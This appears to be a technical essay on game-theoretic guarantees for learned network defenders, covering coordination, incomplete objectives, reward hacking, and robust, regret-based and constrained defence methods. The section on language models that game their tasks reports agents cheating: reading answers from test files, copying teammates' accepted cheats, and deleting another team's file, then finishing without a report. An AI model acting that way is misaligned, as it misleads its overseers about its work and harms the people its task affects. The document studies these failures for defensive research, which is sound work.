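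In the first example, one defender can cover target 1 or 2, another can cover target 2 or 3, and the targets are equally valuable. If the defenders coordinate, they never both cover target 2, and each target is covered with probability 2/3. If they choose independently and each covers its outer target with probability *q*, the middle target is covered with probability 1 − *q*². All three targets are equally covered when *q* = 1 − *q*², which gives a probability of about 0.618, only about 7 per cent lower than with coordination.

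Jiang and colleagues prove that coordination improves the guarantee by a factor of at most 1.58 when the targets are identical and defenders can always skip part of a patrol. They also construct games in which the factor approaches 4/3. The factor has no such limit if the targets differ. Suppose the middle target is so attractive to red that blue must always cover it. Coordinated defenders can take turns there, so each outer target is covered half the time. Without coordination, one defender has to stay in the middle permanently, and red can attack the outer target that this defender leaves uncovered.

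How the defenders choose their strategies matters even more. Jiang and colleagues also consider defenders who commit one after another, each planning as if the later ones didn't exist. Suppose there are two groups of nine identical targets, and each defender can cover either its own whole group or any one target in the other group. They could cover every target if each covered its own group. But the first defender, planning alone, spreads its effort evenly over its ten options and covers each target a tenth of the time. The second does the same, so no target is covered more than a fifth of the time. Training blue agents one at a time and freezing each before starting the next risks the same result.

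The simplest repair is a shared random signal. Farina describes a team that writes several joint plans before the game, puts them in envelopes and draws one at random. The players can draw the same plan without talking if they use something they all see, such as a clock, to set identical random number generators. The team then acts as one player with a mixture over joint plans, and the minimax theorem holds again. Blue agents could share a secret number handed out at the start of each episode. The number has to stay secret, but an intruder with root access to a machine that runs a blue agent might be able to read it.

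Agents that share only a random number can't tell each other what they see. In the eviction game, suppose one blue agent can see where red is hiding. If it can tell the other, they succeed every time. If they share only a coin, the second agent still has to guess, and they succeed half the time, no more often than before. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) uses such players, which it calls spies, to separate the value of communication from that of shared randomness.

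A single agent can have the same problem if it has no memory. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that team equilibria also apply to two-player games in which one player forgets. If an agent had to isolate a host and then restore it in the next step, but couldn't remember which host it had chosen, its two choices would be as independent as those of two separate agents.

A tester needs to decide which value to compare a team with. In the eviction game, the best team without a shared coin falls 1/4 short of the two-player value, and training cannot remove that gap. To find out how much shared randomness matters on a simulator, the tester could train one blue team with a shared random number and one without, then train a new attacker against each.

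## What an incomplete objective does to the defender's guarantee

Blue's guarantee covers only the written objective, which leaves out some of what blue's owners want. This holds even if blue is a single agent, randomises freely and plays an exact minimax strategy. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts between people, which also leave things out, and argues that these gaps are fundamental, not just the result of poor engineering.

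*L̂* is the table of written losses, and *L* is the table of intended losses. Blue's minimax strategy for the written game is *x̂*, and that game's value is *v̂*. The minimax theorem guarantees that blue's expected written loss, *y*ᵀ*L̂x̂*, is at most *v̂* for every red mixture *y*. The owner needs to know how large the expected intended loss, *y*ᵀ*Lx̂*, can get, and whether another blue strategy would have kept it smaller.

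### A cost the reward leaves out

In the two-host game, suppose again that covering host A has a cost, *c*. This time users pay it, and blue's reward omits it. The intended losses are:

| | Blue covers A | Blue covers B |
|---|---|---|
| Red attacks A | *c* | 3 |
| Red attacks B | 1 + *c* | 0 |

Blue trains on the original table, so it covers A three-quarters of the time and its reported worst-case loss is 0.75. Users lose *c* whenever blue covers A, so the true loss is 0.75 + 0.75*c* whichever host red attacks.

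Whether blue should change its strategy depends on *c*. If blue covers A with probability *p*, its intended loss is 3 − (3 − *c*)*p* when red attacks A and (1 + *c*)*p* when red attacks B. Below *c* = 3, raising *p* reduces the first loss and increases the second, and the two are still equal at *p* = 3/4. Blue's strategy is therefore still right, and only the reported loss is wrong. Above *c* = 3, both losses rise with *p*, so blue should never cover A. Red then takes A every time and blue loses 3, which is less than the *c* it would lose by covering A.

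| Hidden cost *c* | Reported loss | True worst-case loss | Lowest achievable | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 8.25 | 3 | 5.25 |

The reported loss is the same in every row, so the owner can't use it to tell a harmless omission from a serious one.

Blue's strategy remains optimal under a moderate *c* because users lose the same amount whichever host red attacks. An omission that depends on red's choice does more harm. In this game, any error in host B's value makes blue's mixture wrong. Suppose B is really worth 2 but the reward values it at 1. Blue should then cover A only 60 per cent of the time, for a worst-case loss of 1.2. It instead covers A 75 per cent of the time and loses 1.5 if red always attacks B.

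### How large the error can be

An owner who knows that every entry in the written table is within *t* of the intended one can be sure that blue's worst-case intended loss is at most 2*t* above the best achievable. Blue's written loss is at most *v̂* against any attack, so its intended loss is at most *v̂* + *t*. Any other blue strategy has a written worst-case loss of at least *v̂*, so its intended worst-case loss is at least *v̂* − *t*.

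This limit can be very loose. With *c* = 4 it allows an avoidable loss of 8, but the actual avoidable loss is 0.75. The limit also grows with episode length. If a reward omits up to 0.2 points of loss per step, *t* is 100 over the 500 steps of a CAGE Challenge 4 episode, and 2*t* is 200, which is more than KEEP's entire loss of 187 against the standard script.

A more precise limit weights each error by how often blue uses the plan concerned. Blue's intended loss to red's attack *i* is at most

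*v̂* + Σⱼ (*L*ᵢⱼ − *L̂*ᵢⱼ)*x̂*ⱼ

For the two hosts this is 0.75 + 0.75*c*, which is exactly right. To correct the guarantee this way, the owner needs to know the omitted costs for every attack red could make, but only for the plans blue uses.

Lanier and colleagues derive a related series of limits on regret, which is how much blue could gain by switching plans while red keeps its current mixture. Let *e*ⱼ be the average omitted cost of blue's plan *j* against red's mixture in the written equilibrium. Put in terms of losses, their tightest limit is

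regret ≤ Σⱼ *x̂*ⱼ*e*ⱼ − (the smallest *e*ⱼ of any blue plan)

Omitting costs from the reward does harm when it makes the plans in blue's mixture look better than they are, relative to the alternatives. If the reward omits the same cost for every plan, the two terms cancel. If it omits costs only for plans that blue doesn't use, regret is zero, because the plans blue rejected are even worse than they looked.

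The looser versions ignore the signs. Let *E*ⱼ be the average size of the error for plan *j*, again against red's mixture. With *c* = 4, the series gives:

| Limit on blue's regret | Value |
|---|---|
| Signed errors | 3 |
| Largest *E*ⱼ plus the average of *E*ⱼ over blue's mixture | 7 |
| Twice the largest *E*ⱼ | 8 |
| Twice the largest error in the table (2*t*) | 8 |

The last two differ when the largest error is for an attack that red seldom or never makes in equilibrium. If the researcher has only an approximate equilibrium, each limit increases by the equilibrium's approximation error.

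In a footnote, Lanier and colleagues point out that these limits depend on the size of the errors, not their origin, so they also cover a misspecified model. However, they study only the errors from their own sampling method. In 240 runs on artificial games, the signed limit averaged a quarter of 2*t*. But they needed the true payoff table to calculate it, and an owner who had a table of intended losses could train blue on that instead. More simulation also reduces sampling error but doesn't add a cost that the model omits.

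### A fixed attacker and one that adapts

A frozen defender can have low regret without a low worst-case loss, or the reverse. When *c* = 2, red attacks A a quarter of the time in the written equilibrium. Against that mixture, blue's intended loss is 2.25, but it would lose only 0.75 by always covering B. Its regret is therefore 1.5, even though its strategy has the lowest worst-case loss available. If blue switched to always covering B, an attacker who adapted would attack A, and blue would lose 3.

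The opposite can happen in the version with a third host, C, which the written reward values at 1/2. Neither side uses C in the written equilibrium. Suppose C is really worth 10, perhaps because it holds backups that the reward's designers forgot. Blue's regret is zero because red's mixture never attacks C. But blue always leaves C uncovered, so it will lose 10 if a red agent attacks there. A better mixture would have limited blue's loss to about 2.3.

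Lanier and colleagues' limits for the attacker would reveal this error, since they weight errors by blue's mixture and cover every attack red could switch to. The defender's limits alone would not reveal it, and tests against fixed scripts can also miss it, even if the scores include every loss the owner cares about.

### Omitted attributes

So far, the owner could at least estimate the limit *t*. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes conditions under which no such limit exists. In its model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and the owner always prefers more of each. A shared constraint limits the attributes, so an agent that reaches it can increase one only by decreasing another. The agent's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

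If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute that its objective omits will be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the agent could reduce it slightly, use what this frees up to increase an attribute that the objective includes, and improve its score.

Whether that is a disaster depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns worlds in which a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad for the owner. More exactly, for every level of utility, the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. In such a world, for any level of utility, however low, optimising the incomplete objective will eventually push the owner's utility down to that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever optimisation method the agent uses. The converse also holds, so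 the result is guaranteed only in worlds where these sets are closed and bounded.

For example, suppose a network's security *s* and availability *a* can add up to at most 10, and the owner's loss is 2⁻ˢ + 2⁻ᵃ. Each extra unit of either attribute halves its part of the loss. Blue's reward counts only security:

| Security | Availability | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.06 |
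| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 15 | −5 | 32.00 |

Training helps the owner at first, because security was too low. After the second row, every improvement in blue's score makes the owner worse off, and the only limit on the loss is how far availability can fall.

In a simulated network, the loss of availability is limited because an episode has a fixed length and a fixed number of users. At worst, nobody can work at any point in the episode. That loss could still be far more than the owner would accept.

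The theorem assumes that blue can always gain security by giving up some of what its reward omits, and it is less clear that this holds in network defence. It is plausible for disconnecting machines, if each disconnection leaves red with fewer routes. It is false in the two-host game, where covering A more often would cost users more but would also expose B. Blue covers A only three times in four however large *c* is, so an opponent can keep blue from pushing an omitted cost to its maximum. The avoidable loss still has no upper limit, because it is 0.75(*c* − 3) for any *c* above 3.

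### When a higher score can mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if some policy scores higher than another on one reward but lower on the other. If a written reward and the intended one are unhackable, a change of policy that raises the written reward cannot lower the intended one.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the owner's values and the robot's reward form a hackable pair, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

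Randomising removes this protection. Suppose one plan is to clean only the attic, and another is to always clean the kitchen and clean the bedroom 90 per cent of the time. The first plan earns more of the reward for the attic and bedroom (1 against an average of 0.9), but the second is worth more to the owner (1.9 against 1). Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can use any stochastic policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

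The proof is simplest for an agent that can draw a complete policy at random, as blue does with a PSRO pool. Suppose two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither gives every policy the same expected value. They then share a best policy and a worst one. For any third policy, under each reward, some mixture of the best and the worst has the same expected value as that policy. If this mixture differed between the two rewards, any mixture in between would be better than the third policy under one reward and worse under the other, which contradicts the assumption. The two rewards must therefore have the same mixture for each policy, so they rank all policies identically.

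Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help. With a finite list of policies, there is always a useful unhackable reward that doesn't reproduce the intended ranking exactly. But a defender that has to mix, as blue does in the two-host game, loses its minimax guarantee if it restricts itself to a finite list of pure plans.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", and the two-host game supports this. They study a single agent in a fixed environment, which for blue means a fixed attacker, but the written and intended objectives can also rank strategies differently by worst-case loss. With *c* = 2 again, covering A 80 per cent of the time has a lower written worst-case loss than covering it 70 per cent of the time (0.8 against 0.9) but a higher intended one (2.4 against 2.3). The written objective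 therefore ranks some strategies wrongly, although it ranks the best one correctly. A trained defender that falls slightly short of minimax could still end up with the strategy in such a pair that has the higher intended loss, but it wouldn't lose much.

The definition is also symmetric, so it counts a policy with a low written score and a high intended score as a problem, although training is unlikely to find one. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

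*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more forgiving definition of reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, which for a network owner could be the defender already in use, and requires the written and intended rewards to be correlated under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the written reward produces a policy that does worse than the base policy on the intended reward.

With *c* = 4, blue's worst-case loss is 3.75. By that measure, blue's policy would count as hacking if the old defender always covered B, which loses at most 3, but as an improvement if the old defender always covered A, which can lose 5. The correlation requirement offers little protection in the first case, because a defender that never covers A never incurs the hidden cost, so the two rewards match perfectly in its records.

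Learning the reward from people's judgements, instead of writing it by hand, doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. People may rate a state highly because it leads to something they want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in one constructed example, even slightly confusing means with ends in a learned reward leads to severe misalignment. For example, an operator might approve of isolating a suspicious machine because it usually stops an intrusion, and a defender could learn from that approval to value isolation itself.

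### Responses that red can provoke

When covering A harms users in a way the objective omits, blue's mixed strategy determines how often that harm occurs. In a real intrusion, red may be able to control that instead.

Suppose blue can respond to an alert, which stops any attack behind it but causes users a loss of 0.02 that the reward omits. A successful attack causes a loss of 3 and can happen only once. Under the written objective, responding to every alert is optimal and guarantees a loss of zero. In a 500-step test with ten attacks, users lose 0.2, which an owner might never notice. But if red sets off a false alert at every step, users lose 10, whereas they would have lost at most 3 if blue had ignored every alert. The owner therefore has to multiply the omitted loss per response by the number of responses red can force, which may be far higher than the number in any test.

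A red agent that trains on the negative of blue's written reward isn't rewarded for causing harm that the reward leaves out. Suppose again that red can choose between a quiet attack that gains 2 and a noisy one that gains 1 and triggers three Restores. If each Restore causes the owner a loss of 1 but the reward leaves that out, the trained attacker chooses the quiet attack. The tester then reports a worst-case loss of 2, although the noisy attack would cause the owner a loss of 4. Counting Restores during the test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the quiet attack doesn't trigger any.

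The same is true of any omitted cost *K* that depends on what both sides do. Training red on the written reward finds the attack that maximises *L̂*, but the owner's worst case is the attack that maximises *L̂* + *K*. Adding *K* to the loss from the attack red finds therefore gives only a lower bound on the owner's worst-case loss.

More computing power doesn't fix an incomplete objective. In the double-oracle loop, both sides' best responses use the written payoffs, so a longer run finds a better solution to the written game. Exploitability can fall to zero while the defender's worst case under the intended payoffs stays the same or gets worse. To find the missing attacks, a tester would have to reward red for causing the omitted harms, and so would have to know what they are.

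Real intruders may not usually care about those costs either. A thief who wants customer records gains nothing directly from slowing down the network. This is a good reason to expect less damage than the worst case, but extortionists and saboteurs may want the disruption that blue's responses cause. False alerts can also help a thief. A Restore in CAGE 4 occupies a blue agent for five steps, so red could use a false alert on one machine to gain time on another.

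Minimax is attractive partly because blue's guarantee holds whatever red wants, but that guarantee covers only the losses written into the objective. For any loss the objective omits, the owner still has to guess the attacker's motives.

### What learned defenders do with different rewards

In *Less is more?*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) tested how the choice of reward affects a learned defender. They used Yawning Titan with machines connected in a line. Red attacked in 90 per cent of steps, and every attack succeeded. Blue could scan the network or restore a machine, and in some versions could also place decoys. They trained 25 defenders for each combination of reward and network, and ran each one for 1,000 episodes.

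They judged every defender by a separate measure that doesn't depend on its reward. Most simulators calculate the reward at the end of a step, so if red takes a machine and blue restores it within the same step, the reward shows no compromise. The new measure looks at the network after every action. The paper describes it as one point for any step with a compromise, but the published scores only make sense as counts of compromised machines. These are the averages per step on a network of 50 machines, where lower is better:

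| Who acts first, and blue's options | +1 if no machine is compromised | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 for each compromised machine | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, no decoys | 0.90 | 19.72 | 7.68 | 0.90 |
| Red, with decoys | 0.90 | 22.84 | 12.53 | 0.90 |
| Blue, no decoys | 12.68 | 26.48 | 8.30 | 0.90 |
| Blue, with decoys | 1.36 | 24.33 | 8.42 | 0 |

The clearest case of an incomplete objective is the reward that penalises the defender only when red compromises every machine. A defender can earn a perfect score under it while red controls 49 of the 50 machines, and the trained defenders left red in control of between 20 and 26 on average. Training with this reward was also very stable, so the training curves would have given a researcher little reason to worry.

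When red acted first, the reward for a clean network produced the best possible defence but overstated its success. Blue collected the full reward at every step, although red had briefly controlled a machine in 90 per cent of them. No available strategy could have prevented this, so the case resembles the two-host game with a small *c*, where the strategy is right even though the number is wrong.

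Defenders trained with the penalty for each compromised machine did worse in the same setting. A defender that ends every step with a clean network gets the maximum under both rewards, so the gap must come from training, which failed to find a policy that would have scored higher under the penalty. When blue acted first and had no decoys, the penalty worked better than the reward for a clean network. A clean network was then possible only in the 10 per cent of steps when red did nothing, so the reward for it was too rare to learn from.

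In their 2026 follow-up, Bates and colleagues added CAGE Challenge 2 and more elaborate rewards, including the standard ones, which penalise blue's actions. The reward that did best on average across all the Yawning Titan networks gave a point for a clean network and deducted one for total compromise, while the standard reward came fourth of five. Defenders trained on the simple rewards also made sparing use of actions that the standard rewards penalise heavily, although the simple rewards did not penalise those actions.

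This is encouraging, because it means a cost can stay low even when the objective omits it. But the defenders faced a fixed attacker in both studies, and they may have restored few machines because that attacker gave them little reason to restore more. Bates and colleagues also measured risk by averaging the worst 5 per cent of episodes, which reflects bad luck against that attacker but not the damage a different attacker could do. Nobody has yet trained an attacker to make these defenders waste their actions.

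### Language models that game their tasks

Language-model defenders usually get their objective as instructions instead of a numerical reward, but they can exploit gaps in it too. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which covers 20 models and gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

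One example Faisal describes resembles the problem of a hidden cost. An agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, where software teams keep compiled files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The other team's work was the attribute omitted from the task, which mentioned disk space.

The low rates for the best models show that an incomplete task description doesn't always lead to gaming. These rates may not apply to a defender under attack, though, because Gray Swan's agents had ordinary tasks and no opponent trying to make them harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never exploited flaws in standard tasks did so more often in harder versions. Red can make blue's job harder, so a cheating rate measured without an opponent could be too low. In the same benchmark, simple changes to the environment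 removed 87.7 per cent of the exploits without reducing success on the tasks, so much of the gaming depended on flaws that were easy to fix.

Gaming can also spread within a team of agents, which is a further risk. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, so the tests were a written objective. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could have seen another agent cheat. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Blue agents that share records of what earned a good score might copy each other in the same way, although Vaid did not test network defence.

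Red can also game its objective. This distorts a test in the other direction, because a tester who counts passes obtained by cheating as successful attacks will blame the defender for intrusions that never happened. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 offensive security tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent legitimately. In the other passes they cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test system's files. The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more when told not to.

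## Defending when the objective is uncertain: robust, regret-based and constrained methods

An owner who can't say exactly what a reward leaves out may still know roughly how large the omission is. In the two-host game, suppose the owner knows only that the hidden penalty *c* for covering host A lies between 0 and 6. Blue should cover A three-quarters of the time if *c* is below 3 and never if it is above 3, so the range doesn't determine blue's best strategy. Several methods still give blue some kind of guarantee, but they differ in what the owner has to specify and how much blue gives up.

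### One range, two rules

If blue covers A with probability *p*, and *p* is at most 3/4, red does best by attacking A. Blue's intended loss is then 3 − 3*p* + *cp*. The worst-case rule assumes that *c* takes its highest possible value, 6. This makes the loss 3 + 3*p*, so blue never covers A and accepts a loss of 3.

The regret rule compares blue's loss with the lowest loss it could have guaranteed if it had known *c*. For *c* = 0, blue loses 3 − 3*p* when it could have lost 0.75, so its regret is 2.25 − 3*p*. For *c* = 6, it loses 3 + 3*p* when it could have lost 3, so its regret is 3*p*. Regret is always largest at one of these two values of *c*. The two regrets are equal at *p* = 3/8, where blue's regret is at most 9/8.

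| How often blue covers A | Loss if *c* = 0 | Loss if *c* = 3 | Loss if *c* = 6 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (worst-case rule) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 3/8 (regret rule) | 1.875 | 3 | 4.125 | 1.125 |
| 3/4 (written objective) | 0.75 | 3 | 5.25 | 2.25 |

An owner who must not lose more than 3 on average needs the worst-case rule. But that rule doesn't account for how likely or how close the other possibilities are. If the top of the range were 3.5 instead of 6, the worst-case rule would still never cover A, while the regret rule would cover A about 64 per cent of the time, with a regret of at most 0.32.

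### When blue doesn't know what red wants

*Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) applies the worst-case rule to red's payoffs. The owner gives a minimum and a maximum for each payoff, without probabilities. For any coverage blue chooses, each target then has a minimum and a maximum value to red. Red can always get at least the largest of these minimums, so it might attack any target whose maximum is at least that large. Blue chooses the coverage that maximizes its own worst-case payoff over those targets.

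In the version of the two-host game where blue loses 3 if red takes A and 6 if red takes B, blue might know that red gains 3 from A but only that it gains between 1 and 2 from B. If blue covers A with probability *p*, red expects 3(1 − *p*) from A and at most 2*p* from B, so B becomes a possible target when *p* reaches 3/5. Blue should therefore cover A just under 60 per cent of the time, which limits its average loss to about 1.2. If blue had assumed that red's gain from B was exactly 1, it would have covered A 75 per cent of the time and expected to lose 0.75. An attacker who valued B even slightly more would then have attacked B, and blue would have lost an average of 4.5.

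The algorithm guesses a payoff for blue, checks whether blue has enough resources to guarantee it, and adjusts the guess. It solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time an exact method needed for 300 targets. In random games, the robust strategy did slightly worse than the standard one when the owner's original estimates were right. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) extends the idea to games with several moves, using a program of about the same size as the one for known payoffs.

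Kiekintveld and colleagues assume that blue knows its own payoffs exactly, so their guarantee does not apply when blue's objective is incomplete. The worst-case rule can handle an incomplete objective if blue also assumes that red wants to do as much harm as possible. Blue then puts the highest value in each range into its loss table and solves the usual linear program, which is how the rule led blue never to cover A.

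### Less regret, and better questions

*Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) starts from the same ranges for red's payoffs but minimises blue's largest regret. In the paper's example, blue can cover one of three targets. Red's payoff at each target is between 0 and 10 if the target is uncovered and between −4 and 0 if it is covered.

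| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue's payoff, covered / uncovered | −6 / −7 | 5 / −6 | 3 / −5 |

The worst-case rule always covers target 1 because this guarantees blue at least −6, even though covering it raises blue's payoff there by only one point. If red attacks target 2, blue gets −6 when covering that target would have given it 5, a regret of 11. The regret rule covers target 1 34 per cent of the time, target 2 44 per cent and target 3 22 per cent, which keeps regret to at most 6.2. Its worst-case payoff is about −6.7, only 0.7 below the worst-case rule's guarantee.

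Regret is much harder to compute, because blue's best alternative changes with red's payoffs. The algorithm resembles the double-oracle loop. It finds the strategy with the least regret over a short list of cases, searches for the case in which that strategy does worst, adds it to the list, and repeats. The algorithm took about ten minutes on games with 50 targets. Its search for the worst case is approximate, but in tests the results were at most 1 per cent worse than those of slower solvers.

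If the remaining regret is too large, the owner can ask an expert to narrow the ranges. In the two-host game, the best question is whether *c* is above 3. With either answer, blue knows what to do and its regret falls to zero. Asking whether *c* is above 1 is less useful, since a "yes" still leaves a regret of 0.9.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ways of choosing such questions automatically. Picking the question with the largest average reduction in regret worked best with five targets but was too slow with 20. For larger games, they assumed that each answer would rule out the payoffs responsible for the current regret. Choosing questions this way reduced regret significantly faster than choosing them at random.

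### Keeping the objectives apart

So far, the owner has had to measure security losses on the same scale as the burden on users. *An Extended Study on Multi-Objective Security Games*, by Brown, An and colleagues, avoids this by giving blue several objectives. Its example is the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which protects 70 metro stations from fare evaders, ordinary criminals and terrorists. Fare evasion costs over $5 million a year, but there is no obvious way to express the harm from a terrorist attack as lost fare revenue.

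The owner specifies a separate payoff table for each type of attacker. The algorithm then maximises one objective while requiring minimum levels of the others, and repeats this with different minimums. This produces strategies on the Pareto frontier, where blue can't improve one objective without making another worse. The frontier can contain infinitely many strategies, so the algorithm produces a sample and people make the final choice. The department had said it would prefer a set of alternatives to a single answer.

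The same approach can treat security and the cost to users as separate objectives. In the two-host game, for *p* from 0 to 3/4, blue's loss to attacks is 3 − 3*p* and users bear the hidden cost a fraction *p* of the time. All these values of *p* are on the frontier, and raising *p* above 3/4 makes both objectives worse. Along the frontier, raising *p* by 0.1 always reduces the loss to attacks by 0.3 and increases the average cost to users by a tenth of the hidden cost, so the owner only has to judge whether the hidden cost is more or less than 3. The method does not guarantee any particular loss.

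### The written reward as evidence

A reward designer usually has particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. The owner has to supply that environment, a set of possible intended rewards, and a prior probability for each. If *w* is a candidate for the intended reward, its probability after seeing the written one is proportional to

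*P*(*w*) × exp(*β* *w*·*φ*) / *Z*(*w*)

Here *P*(*w*) is the prior, and *φ* is a list of average feature values, such as time spent on grass, for the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. *w*·*φ* is how good that behaviour is according to *w*, *β* measures how reliable the designer is, and *Z*(*w*) adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done. If a feature never appears in training, its weight affects only the prior, so the agent remains uncertain about that weight.

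An agent that maximizes the average reward ignores this uncertainty. In the two-host game, a defender that believed *c* was 2.9 on average would cover A three-quarters of the time, just as it would if it knew *c* was 2.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample several possible rewards and choose the path whose lowest reward across those samples is highest.

They tested this in a grid world where a robot had to reach a target. The designer's reward favoured dirt over grass. The training maps contained no lava, but it covered 5 per cent of the test maps. In the hardest version, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell, with no label for lava. It still entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, because the unfamiliar numbers left it unsure what the designer wanted. When the written reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier, both robots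 did worse.

The method has no minimax guarantee, and its caution also keeps the robot away from good things it hasn't seen before. It also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers. No opponent places the lava in the robot's environment, but in network defence red has a reason to create unfamiliar situations if they make blue hesitate.

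### Limits on what blue may do

An owner who can't put a price on a harmful response may still be able to say how often it is acceptable. Write *K*ᵢⱼ for the number of such responses when red plays *i* and blue plays *j*, and *B* for the limit. Blue's linear program becomes:

minimise *v* subject to Σⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ ≤ *v* and Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ ≤ *B* for every red strategy *i*

with *x* still a probability distribution. If a solution exists, blue's average written loss is at most *v* and its average number of harmful responses is at most *B*, whatever red does within the game. The price is a higher *v*. In the two-host game, limiting coverage of A to 3/8 of the time gives the same strategy as the regret rule and raises the written loss from 0.75 to 1.875.

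A limit on every episode is stricter than a limit on the average, and red may be able to use it up. In the earlier example of a defender that responds to alerts, users lose 0.02 from each response and 3 from one successful attack. With a limit of 50 responses per episode, users lose at most 1 from responses, but red can set off 50 false alerts and then attack freely, for a total loss of 4. This is better than the 10 users could lose without a limit, but worse than the 3 they would lose if blue ignored every alert.

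*Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (2026) solves a different adversarial safety problem exactly. The payoff in its Stackelberg game is a safety margin, which the defender maximises and the attacker minimises. Solving one linear program for each region of the defender's options is enough to find the equilibrium. The method requires an explicit mathematical description of both sides' options, which researchers don't have for a learned defender in a simulator.

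### Safety contracts in CAGE Challenge 4

Silva (2026) added limits to learned defenders in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*. The safety contract allows a team of five blue agents 50 Restores per episode, 10 Restores without a visible alert, and 20 changes to traffic rules. Silva chose these numbers as a stress test and expects a real owner to set different ones.

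During training, each type of response *k* has a price *λ*ₖ, which the learner subtracts from its reward signal. After each batch of episodes, the price changes to

max(0, *λ*ₖ + 0.01 × (average use − budget))

If a team averaged 355 Restores, the penalty for each Restore would rise by about 3 at each update. The team also can't take any more actions that count against a budget once it has used up that budget, and an agent with no acceptable action does nothing.

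The main comparison used three training runs of 200 episodes for each learned defender below. The constrained defender adds penalties and a block to the reward-only defender. The full system also tries to track the attacker, gives extra weight to bad episodes, and predicts how an intrusion would spread after each possible response.

| Defender | Average score | Restores per episode | Episodes over the Restore budget |
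|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
| Random actions | −5,149 | 426 | 100% |
| Reward only | −3,979 | 355 | 100% |
| Constrained | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Full system | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

The limits changed how the defenders behaved. The constrained defender exceeded the Restore budget in only two of 600 episodes, and in none of 120 episodes on networks with new layouts. But it scored slightly worse than doing nothing, which meets every budget, and the full system scored much worse. Silva argues that the lower score is necessary for a defender that an owner could deploy, but an owner would have no reason to deploy either of these instead of leaving the network alone.

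The trade-off may also be much less severe than the table suggests. H-MARL Expert, one of the reference defenders that Rice and colleagues audited, had no explicit budget, yet it averages about 37 Restores per episode, which is within Silva's limit, and scores about −136. Silva found that every reward-only learner broke the budget in every episode, but those learners were far from good at the task.

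The 0.3 per cent figure covers only Restores, and the system can exceed its other budgets even when it stays within that one. In a run of 100 episodes, Silva added a model that predicted when the full system would go over budget. The share of episodes over the Restore budget fell to 5 per cent, but the team broke the limit on traffic changes in 31 per cent of episodes and averaged 105 changes against a budget of 20. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the prices from that of the hard block. The full system averaged 48.2 Restores, which suggests that it often stopped because it had none left.

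Silva then froze one defender of each kind and trained a red agent against it for 20 updates. The largest drop from the first update's score was 1,147 points for the reward-only defender, 476 for the constrained defender and 541 for the full system. This is only weak evidence that limits make a defender more robust. If a defender already does no better than an undefended network, its score has less room to fall. The full system also finished 680 points above its starting score, so the red agent was not reliably learning better attacks.

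The test also reports only scores, so it doesn't show whether red could make blue exceed its budgets or waste them before the real attack. Training red to maximise the number of Restores blue uses would test whether blue can be made to exceed its budgets, and rewarding red for damage done after a budget runs out would test whether blue can be made to waste it.

### Concerns nobody listed

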